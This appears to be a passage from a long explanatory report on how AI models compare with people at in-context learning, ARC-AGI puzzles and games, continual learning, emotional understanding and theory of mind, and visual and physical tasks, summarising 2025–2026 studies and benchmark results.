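But it could learn only characters, because the researchers had built in the idea of strokes. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a much more general system could also learn from examples. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word fragment, yet if its input contained a few English words with their French translations, it would translate the next one. In one test, the developers told it that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and it used the word in a sensible sentence. Researchers call this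 in-context learning, because the model adapts to its input (the context) while its weights stay the same.

### How a model can learn without changing its weights

A transformer holds a list of numbers for each word of its input and revises those lists layer by layer. Parts called attention heads move information from one word to another. A head calculates a set of numbers called a query for the current word and a set called a key for each earlier word. It multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the results. The higher the total for an earlier word, the more information the head copies from it.

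Two such heads in different layers can form an "induction head", the best-understood mechanism of in-context learning. If the input is "dax kiki wug bouba dax", the first head labels each word with the word before it, so "kiki" is labeled "dax" and "bouba" is labeled "wug".

| Position | Word | Label added by the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dax | – |
| 2 | kiki | after "dax" |
| 3 | wug | after "kiki" |
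| 4 | bouba | after "wug" |
| 5 | dax | after "bouba" |

The second head compares the current word, "dax", with the labels. It finds a match at position 2 and copies "kiki" from there, which makes "kiki" more likely to come next. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because position 2 initially holds no record that "dax" came before it.

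None of these words need to have appeared in the model's training data. The model's weights contain a general procedure for finding the previous occurrence of the current word and repeating what followed it. Similarly, the IBM 650's payroll program applied the same instructions to whatever wages were stored in the computer's drum memory.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 transformers at many points during training. Induction heads formed early, during the same short period when the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers switched off these heads in small models, much of that improvement disappeared. They suggested that large models use a looser version that matches similar words as well as identical ones, and so could handle translation as well as exact repetition.

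Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) later reported an experiment that intervened directly on Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta. Blocking this pattern of attention in 1 per cent of the induction heads hurt performance about as much as removing those heads entirely. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares this explanation with a rival one, in which "function vector" heads condense the examples into a summary of the task. Neither mechanism explains by itself how a model works out the rules of an unfamiliar game, which also takes many steps of written reasoning.

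### A child's words and a model's words

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), children hear or read fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, and language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. That range fits GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on about 300 billion tokens, but it is too low for newer models. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the upper limit for a child.

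One objection is that evolution has already shaped a child's brain, so a fair comparison would count it as part of the child's training. But Erdil's comparison of the genome with the brain suggests that evolution mostly supplied a good method of learning. That would explain why children need so little data, but it doesn't make the difference between children and machines any smaller.

Children also see and touch things. The computer scientist Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the two optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models of the time. But most of this data is repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't be the main reason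 children need so few words.

The strongest objection is that a model's training serves a huge number of tasks. Qwen3's text covered 119 languages and dialects, along with computer code and more science than anyone could read in a lifetime. Dividing the training data among everything a model can do leaves a much smaller amount for each skill. Still, an equal share for each language would be more than 2,000 childhoods' worth of words. Researchers have also tried training models on no more words than a child hears, but Margondai and colleagues report that even systems designed for this purpose rarely match models trained on far more data.

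The ratio therefore shows a large human advantage in learning from scratch. But neither an adult learning a card game nor a trained model starts from scratch, so comparing how quickly they learn something new requires a test that neither has seen before.

### The ARC-AGI tests

The researcher François Chollet designed such a test, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. He argued that intelligence should mean how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how skilled it already is. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry.

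People find them easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, scored about 20 per cent with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5 per cent by briefly training a network on each puzzle's examples before answering. Unlike in-context learning, this changes the network's weights. Soon afterwards OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, made another large advance.

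ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps or several rules at once. ARC-AGI-3, released a year later, replaced the grids with simple video games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| What the solver must find | A rule | Several combined rules | The rules and the goal of a game |
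| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | A few minutes for most games |
| Early machine score | About 20% | Under 5% | Under 1% |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The last row comes from results on the website of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The row makes parts of the July survey by Margondai and colleagues look dated, because the survey still listed the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as a lasting human advantage.

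High scores on the two grid tests may partly reflect practice. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, so that few of the real puzzles are new to it. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that this has happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly named the colours ARC uses for each number, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

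The foundation took more care with ARC-AGI-3. It published only 25 games, deliberately made the 110 private ones different, and required each new game to differ from the others and from existing video games. Companies could still have trained their models on puzzle games in general, but memorising particular answers would not help much.

### Counting moves

A player can solve a game by trying everything, so ARC-AGI-3 also measures how many moves each level takes. If a typical successful person needs h moves and the machine needs a, the machine's score for the level is

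(h ÷ a)²,

with the ratio capped at 1.15. A machine that takes 20 moves where the person took 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, because a player can sometimes finish an early one by luck. Thinking between moves costs nothing, so the score measures how much experience of the game a player needs and ignores how much computation it uses.

The foundation says that people can solve all the games, but it had ten people try each one and required only two to finish. The value of h is roughly the median among people who completed the level, which leaves out anyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. A score of 100 per cent is therefore well above what most people would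 achieve.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

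### Why one model got two scores

The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. Models reason in private text before each move. The standard harness discards that reasoning after every move, so the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness uses OpenAI's own system, which keeps the reasoning and summarises it when it grows too long.

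OpenAI had complained about this in July, when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The model couldn't see the plans behind its earlier moves, so it had to interpret the game afresh on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later confirmed that the setting matters greatly.

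| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large when the settings match. Astra did nearly as well at low effort as at high when its reasoning was preserved. It needed much more effort under the standard harness, presumably because it had to work out much of the game again before every move.

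The missing 37 points therefore measure memory within a session much more than the ability to work out a rule. The higher score seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a human player also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats every company's model alike and that a truly general system should manage with its own notes. The lower score is also useful because it indicates how much a model can pass on through notes alone, which matters for learning over months.

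With reasoning preserved and effort at maximum, Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that leading models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to keep needing far more exploration than people, even in games they solved. Astra recorded the rules in its own compact shorthand. For example, its plan for moving two coloured mechanisms included "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

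Astra cost much more than a person. Its run at maximum effort with reasoning preserved cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished.

Harnesses can also raise scores in ways that reveal less about the model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They reached 99 per cent without changing any weights, but these were the public games, which developers can study in advance. The foundation had already found that this kind of success may not carry over to other games. With a specially built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at zero on another.

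### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

After Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that the model meets that standard. The games have fixed rules, clear endings and only a few controls, and the same move always has the same effect. Someone learning to run a restaurant has to cope with unreliable suppliers and customers who change their minds, and may never find out which decision caused a bad month. ARC Prize had said at the launch, before the machines succeeded, that a perfect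 score would not prove that a system was AGI.

The newest results don't change that argument, but they show that Astra's result was not due to chance. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in November with its reasoning preserved and 70.3 per cent with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a wider gap than the OpenAI models, scoring 97.5 per cent with its reasoning preserved and 49.8 per cent with the standard harness.

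Smaller systems have also advanced. In this year's contest, where programs had to run on limited hardware without internet access, the winner scored 72.56 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-3 games. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Why new learning overwrites old

A person who learns a second card game doesn't normally forget the first, but neural networks often lose an old skill when they are trained on a new one. McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989, after they taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned the new sums, it lost the old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is the attempt to build systems that keep learning without it.

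Two weights are enough to show how it happens. Suppose a network's output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and both weights are 1. It has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2. Now someone trains it, on that example alone, to give 3 for the input (1, 0). Since x₂ is zero, changing w₂ has no effect on the error, so training leaves it alone and raises w₁ to 3. The new answer is right, but the old input now gives 4.

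Setting w₁ to 3 and w₂ to −1 solves both problems. Training on both examples together would find these values, but training on the new example alone provides no signal that the old answer has become wrong. In a language model, billions of weights each contribute to many skills, so learning something new can damage an old skill in many more ways.

One way to reduce forgetting is to mix old examples with the new ones, but that requires storing the old data and training on it again. Another is to limit changes to the weights that matter most for existing skills, but that leaves less capacity for new ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that models forget less when they learn from scores on their own attempts than when they learn to copy supplied answers, because the scored training changes their behaviour less.

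Besides forgetting old material, models can struggle to learn new material. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tried to teach a model the contents of short passages by updating its weights, then asked it questions without showing it the text. Training on a passage alone raised accuracy only from 32.7 to 33.5 per cent. When they rewarded the model for writing better study material from each passage, accuracy rose to 47.0 per cent. But as they taught it a series of passages, it gradually got worse on the earlier ones. A person usually learns more from reading a page once, and doesn't forget last week's reading as a result.

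### Notes in place of memory

Most products avoid the problem by keeping the model's weights fixed and relying on saved text, such as the handover documents in Velez and colleagues' persuasion experiment.

Recent ARC-AGI-3 entries take the idea further. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its guesses about a game with short runs of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which it can still use after its input fills up and starts again. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard with a single graphics processor and no training of its weights on the test games. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the contest's best-paper prize with a different method, which keeps a complete record of what the model saw and did and lets the model search that record with code.

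Notes are a good substitute for remembering facts, decisions and explicit rules. In some ways they are better than human memory, since another copy of the model can use them immediately and a person can correct them. They work less well for tacit knowledge, such as a chess master's feeling for a position, which a beginner could not learn from a file of advice. A model with extensive notes also has to find and apply the right one every time, using the same weights it started with.

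Researchers and executives disagree about whether this stands in the way of human-level AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay that it does. He imagined teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then sending them away and writing instructions for the next. Nobody would learn to play, however good the instructions became. He thinks people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context and learn from small failures.

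Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in early 2026 that continual learning might not be a barrier. A model that has learned a great deal in training has less to learn afterwards, and an input of a million tokens can hold what a person would take days or weeks to read. Developers can also retrain their models. OpenAI tested four new versions of its leading models on ARC between July and mid-November 2026, so a model that can't update itself may soon have a successor with more knowledge.

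The ARC-AGI-3 results support Amodei on tasks whose rules a learner can work out in one sitting and write down. Astra started out knowing nothing about a game and learned to play it better than most people without any change to its weights. But these games were designed so that a newcomer could finish in about 20 minutes, and none of them is like learning to play the saxophone. Retraining doesn't fully answer Patel either, because a new version learns from the data its developers choose, which may leave out everything one user spent months teaching the old version.

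## Can machines understand emotion, and does it matter if they feel none?

A nurse notices that a patient has gone quiet, works out that he is afraid of tomorrow's operation, and says something that calms him. She may also feel for him. People tend to do all these things together and call it "understanding", but a machine might do some of them without the others.

Language models now do better than most people on written tests of what someone is feeling and what might help. They are less reliable at keeping track of who knows what and predicting how people will act as a result. Their replies can comfort people, though less so when people know a machine wrote them. Nobody knows whether models feel anything.

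### Recognising an emotion

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) cites an article reporting that by 2018 software could match people at recognising emotions in video, sound and text. Matching people usually means giving the same label as human judges, because nobody can check what the person being judged really felt. Software trained on those labels can therefore copy the judges' mistakes, such as taking a polite smile for pleasure.

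Most tests of language models skip this step by describing the signs in words. In one question from *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a teacher reads out the mistakes in a boy's essay, the class laughs, and the boy squeezes out a smile and laughs along. The model has to say what he really feels. But the question already describes the smile as forced, and noticing that may be the hardest part in a real classroom.

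### Emotional-intelligence tests

Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five published tests that psychologists use to measure emotional intelligence in people. The models included ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.

Two of the tests ask what someone is feeling. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the choices are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The other three tests ask what to do about a feeling. For example, a colleague tells you in tears that he is losing his job, ten minutes before you have a meeting. You could listen for a while and risk being late, cancel the meeting and take him for a coffee, or choose one of three less sympathetic options.

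Each model took each test ten times. The researchers compared the results with the scores of the people who took the tests when psychologists first tried them out.

| Test | What it asks | Models (% correct) | People (% correct) | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | What someone feels | 78 | 60 | 200 |
| GEMOK-Blends | Which two emotions someone feels | 85 | 67 | 180 |
| STEM | What someone upset should do | 78 | 52 | 112 |
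| GECo Regulation | How to handle your own feelings | 86 | 56 | 149 |
| GECo Management | How to handle another person's feelings | 75 | 45 | 149 |

The models scored 81 per cent on average and the people 56 per cent. Even the weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76 per cent. Questions that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models, with a correlation of 0.46.

The models may have seen the answers before, since the questions in three of the tests are freely available online. But copyright protects the questions in GECo Regulation, and the models' lead there was 30 points, compared with 18 on the two tests of what someone feels. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, which they gave to 467 people along with the originals. People scored 63 per cent on the new versions and 62 per cent on the old ones, and those who did well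 on one tended to do well on the other. Most of the new scenarios were not close copies of the originals. The new tests varied in quality, and one was so easy that people averaged 93 per cent, but a model that had only memorised answers would be unlikely to write usable questions.

A more serious objection is that the tests measure whether someone knows the right answer. A shy person may know that a newcomer should make an effort to talk to colleagues, and still eat lunch alone. Psychologists use the tests because people who know more about emotions tend to handle them better. Their colleagues, for example, find them warmer and more competent in conflicts at work. Researchers have found this link in people, but would have to establish it separately for machines.

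The answers scored as correct also come from expert opinion or psychological theory. GECo Management has 20 questions, and each of five styles of handling conflict, including avoidance, is the correct answer to four of them. Someone who would always cancel the meeting and comfort the colleague therefore loses marks, while a model trained on the theory has an advantage over a student who hasn't read it.

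The models' lead over people is smaller on a newer test. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents 137 questions about social situations in China, in which the test-taker ranks three possible responses from best to worst. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got the whole order right 75.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70.4 per cent for 14 educated adults. The models were consistently weak on communication, especially conversations with several turns, non-verbal signals, and keeping in step with another person. Written tests measure these skills least well, so the results may overstate the models' ability.

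### Keeping track of what other people know

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and know "theory of mind". In their best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look for the marble in the basket understands that Sally can believe something false. Language models are trained on many versions of this story, so a model's correct answer is weak evidence that it has this ability.

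Tong and colleagues collected 46 kinds of task from psychology, some rarely used to test machines, and turned them into 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. They tested 22 models from 2023 to 2025. The best, such as GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, got over 80 per cent right overall. On questions about emotions, desires and figurative speech, most results were between 80 and 95 per cent.

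The models did much worse on some tasks that people find straightforward. In one group of tasks, two human annotators chose the same answer over 90 per cent of the time, but the models' average accuracy was only 30 to 80 per cent, depending on the task. On questions about what another person can see, the typical model got about 20 per cent right, which is worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Tong and colleagues see this as an example of Moravec's paradox, because the models could explain hidden feelings but failed at things small children can do.

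The lowest scores may be due to weak spatial reasoning. In one question, a die has pictures instead of dots, and the model has to work out which picture faces someone across the table. In another, it has to describe four objects on a table as they appear to someone sitting at the left-hand side. A model could fail both because it is bad at rotating objects in space, even if it understands that other people see things differently. The models that Tan and colleagues compared with children also scored at chance on mental rotation.

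GPT-5.1's result on the "see-know" task is better evidence for the paradox. The task tests whether a model understands that what people know depends on what they have seen, which children learn early. GPT-5.1 scored 62 per cent on this task, compared with 96 per cent on questions about hidden emotions.

Both results have limits. The range of 30 to 80 per cent comes from averages that include models as old as Llama 2, so it is a poor guide to how well the best systems perform. Every model also had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, which may have lowered its score.

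Results for newer models are hard to interpret. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) reran 2,154 of the CogToM questions in English. GPT-5.6-Luna got 81.5 per cent right, which seems to show little progress since GPT-5.1. But GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, scored 78.1 per cent in the same experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the steady improvement that Tong and colleagues found. Until someone explains the GPT-3.5 score, the rerun is weak evidence for or against recent progress.

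### What Amy thinks Ben thinks

People also think about what others think of them and of third parties. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that most tests of this ability are easier than they look.

Suppose Amy and Ben both watch a cake go into a cupboard. A model asked where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is can answer correctly by naming the last place the cake was put, because both people's beliefs depend on the same event. Now suppose Ben goes out and Amy moves the cake to the fridge. Amy believes the cake is in the fridge, but she thinks Ben believes it is still in the cupboard, so the model has to track the two beliefs separately.

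You and colleagues define a question's "effective order" as the number of different events needed to answer it. In Hi-ToM, an existing test, only 2.5 per cent of questions with four layers of belief had an effective order of four. The researchers then wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer depended on a different event.

| Layers of belief | GPT-6 Sol (% correct) | Average of four models (% correct) |
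|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 73.5 |
| 2 | 62.0 | 44.6 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 43.6 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 36.0 | 21.9 |

This doesn't show that people are better. In a small pilot with three stories, people got only about 9 per cent of the four- and five-layer questions right, though unlike the models, they couldn't reread the stories. Their score on four-layer questions rose from 6.7 to 41.7 per cent when the questions allowed a shortcut. Most people apparently manage everyday life without tracking beliefs this deeply.

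The best remedy is to give part of the reasoning to an ordinary program. In a study by You and colleagues, each model read a story once and listed who had seen what, and who knew that they had seen it. The program then worked out the answers from the list. On the written stories, GPT-6 Sol got 42 per cent of four-layer questions right when it reasoned step by step, and 76 per cent with the program's help. The model could extract most of the relevant facts, but it made mistakes when it had to combine them by itself.

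### Using what one knows about other people

Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed tube of crisps that have gone mouldy. Some models correctly identify that she doesn't know about the mould but fail to predict that she will pay for the crisps rather than complain about them, which should be just as easy.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) measured this with SimpleToM, a set of such stories. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly identified what the person knew 99.4 per cent of the time but correctly predicted what they would do only 28.9 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two options. Presumably the model's own knowledge of the mould influenced its prediction.

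Reminding the model to consider the person's state of mind raised the second score to 63.2 per cent. Much of the problem was therefore that the model didn't use what it knew. Larger models may do better, but a model's size and age don't reliably predict its score. Chung and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-Luna got only 49.7 per cent on their selection of SimpleToM questions, although their odd result for GPT-3.5 is a reason to treat this figure with caution too.

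A game designed at Google tests the same ability without asking about beliefs. In Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues' *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and must choose the same word without communicating. For example, one copy might be a chef and the other a sailor, and the words might be "oven", "anchor", "galley" and "time".

- If both know each other's professions, they should choose "galley", which suits them both.
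- If only the chef knows both professions, the chef should choose "anchor", because the sailor has no reason to think about kitchens.
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "time", since each would otherwise pick a word that means nothing special to the other.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose as expected nearly every time in the first two situations, but had trouble in the third unless it was instructed to think about what the other player knew. Most of the 13 smaller models succeeded only about 20 to 30 per cent of the time in the second situation, usually because the better-informed player failed to account for how little the other one knew. A review of the field, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), similarly concludes that models match people on static tests, but that the connection between how they represent beliefs and how they plan actions is brittle.

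For a nurse or a salesperson, keeping track of what the other person knows matters more than scoring well on an emotional-intelligence test. A salesperson who can name a customer's feelings but forgets what the customer hasn't been told will still say the wrong thing.

### Do the replies help?

The best-known comparison of written empathy predates most of these models. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions from an online forum where doctors had volunteered answers, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals who didn't know which was which rated 45 per cent of the chatbot's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with under 5 per cent of the doctors'. The chatbot's replies were about four times as long, and the doctors were answering strangers in their spare time. The chatbot's replies sounded caring to the health professionals, but patients did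 not rate them, so the experiment did not measure whether they made anyone feel better.

People respond less favorably to a message when they think AI wrote it. In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than messages from other people did, but that people felt less heard when they learned a message came from AI. In 2025 Matan Rubin and colleagues reported nine experiments with 6,282 participants. AI wrote the replies, but participants who were told that a person had written them found them more empathic and supportive. The difference was greatest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and smaller for those that mainly showed an understanding of the problem.

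Blind ratings therefore overstate how much comfort people can get from a companion they know is artificial. They are still useful for separating the quality of the writing from people's feelings about the writer. Machines have done well on the writing since 2023. Their remaining disadvantage comes from what people believe about them, so better writing cannot remove it.

Treatment trials measure whether people get better, which is more important than ratings. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot trained for mental health care, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. About half used it for four weeks while the rest were on a waiting list. After four weeks, scores on a 27-point scale among those with depression had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group. After eight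 weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points, so the advantage lasted at least a month beyond the main treatment period.

The participants knew they were talking to a machine, so the benefit didn't depend on mistaking it for a person. But the trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, so some of the benefit may have come from getting any attention at all. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety. The trial supports using such a chatbot when the alternative is no treatment, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot does as well as a therapist.

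Evidence on loneliness is more mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, but they followed people for a week at most. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week experiment with 981 people in 2025 and found that those who used a chatbot most each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Neither experiment can show what happens to someone who relies on a chatbot for company for years.

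### Does care need feeling?

The psychologist Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, argued in 2023 that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy. On this view, sympathy is valuable partly because the person offering it gives something up. A friend who sits up with you all night loses sleep and chooses you over other things they could have done. A machine that would produce the same words for anyone, at any hour and without effort, hasn't chosen you. Its words may be exactly right and still not show that somebody cares, which is what you wanted.

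This argument is more than prejudice against machines, because people would object in the same way if they discovered that a friend's condolence letter came from a template, even if it had comforted them. The experiments on labels fit the argument, since people discounted AI's replies most when those replies expressed a shared feeling.

The functional reply is that treatment aims to help the patient, so the therapist's feelings matter only if they affect the result. A surgeon can save a patient's life while thinking about something else. Schlegel and colleagues make a moderate version of this case, arguing that many applications can give good advice and make people feel heard without feeling anything, and that machines are more consistent than people, whose emotional skills vary with mood and fatigue. A tired nurse, for example, may feel concern for a patient but fail to show it.

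Experiments can settle part of this disagreement. Researchers could give two groups of patients the same machine-written replies for several months, telling one group truthfully that a machine wrote them and having a human therapist deliver them to the other. They could then compare how well the patients recover. If both groups did equally well, feeling would be unnecessary for that result. If the therapist's group did better, researchers could investigate whether the therapist's concern or the patients' belief in it was the cause. Repeated experiments could also show whether people's tendency to value replies less when they come from AI weakens as they get used to AI.

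No trial can show whether being cared about is good in itself, apart from any effect on health or mood. Someone may reasonably prefer a clumsy visit from a friend to a perfect reply from a machine, even if the machine would leave them feeling better. That is a judgement about what people should value, and it matters much more in friendship than in treatment for insomnia. Whether a definition of human-level AI must include feeling is a separate question.

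### The dispute over whether models feel

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. According to Business Standard's report, *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, the company has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer.

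We can't learn much by asking models whether they feel emotions. They learned to write from people who describe their feelings, so they could produce convincing descriptions whether or not they felt anything, and developers can train them to claim or deny having feelings. High scores on emotional-intelligence tests don't help either, because the questions are about the feelings of invented characters.

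Public opinion is no better as evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a survey of a representative sample of Americans in which most people attributed at least some conscious experience to ChatGPT, and more frequent users tended to attribute more. Frequent users may have noticed something real, or they may find it hard to regard a fluent conversational partner as a machine.

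## How far behind are machines at seeing and handling the physical world?

In most tests of conversation, learning and emotion, people have already converted the world into text or neat grids for the machine. Moravec's claim was about perceiving the world directly and moving around in it. Machines have progressed much further in perception than in movement, though they still have surprising trouble with some visual tasks.

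### The network of 2012

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest. It got 15.3 per cent of the photographs wrong, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

The network's first layer slid small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position, a filter multiplied its weights by the brightness values underneath and added up the results. The total was high wherever the picture contained the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Later layers did the same with the output of earlier ones, so they could respond to combinations of edges, then to larger shapes such as a dog's face. Because each filter was used across the whole picture, the network didn't have to learn what an edge looks like separately for each part of it.

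Yann LeCun had used similar networks to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s. The Toronto group had far more labelled pictures and trained its network on two graphics processors, which took five or six days.

People can name the main object in a photograph at a glance. Machines do worse when they have to compare parts of a picture. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, the best model read clocks with hands correctly 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for people.

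### Puzzles that need a second look

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *An Exam for Active Observers* with ActiveVision, a set of 85 picture puzzles of 17 kinds. In one kind, the solver follows a rope that crosses over itself many times, starting from a marked end, and lists the labelled points along the way. In another, the solver sees the outline of a fabric patch and counts the patches on a piece of linen that have exactly that shape. A model that reduces the first picture to "a tangled rope with labels" has lost the information it needs to solve the puzzle.

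Three people averaged 96.1 per cent and took about half a minute per puzzle. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 per cent, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 per cent. No model solved any of the five rope puzzles, and none solved more than one of the five patch puzzles.

Longer reasoning hardly helped. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased the cost per puzzle nearly a hundredfold, but its score rose only from 2.4 to 10.6 per cent. It also scored 2.4 per cent when it couldn't see the pictures. When models had to trace a line, they usually went wrong within the first step or two rather than gradually losing their place.

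Models did better as agents that could write and run their own image-processing code. This way, Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6 per cent of the puzzles, and each puzzle took about 14 minutes and cost about $7.63. The code was good at comparing shapes but poor at following lines. In one maze, an agent's program misclassified a shadowed hedge as a path, and the agent accepted the result, though a person would have seen the mistake at a glance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model with poor vision can't detect when its code is wrong.

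The researchers used only five puzzles of each kind and deliberately chose pictures that are hard to put into words. The result therefore measures one weakness, related to the models' poor mental rotation, and not machine vision in general. It may also be out of date, since they tested neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models did far better at the ARC-AGI-3 games, but models receive those games as grids of numbers, so the improvement may not carry over to photographs.

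### What it takes to fold a towel

A robot that folds laundry has to find a towel's edge by sight and then touch it. *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, from the Californian robot maker Figure, describes some of the steps. The robot picks a towel from a mixed pile and puts back any extra one that comes with it. It then untangles the towel, traces an edge with its thumb and pinches the corners before it starts to fold.

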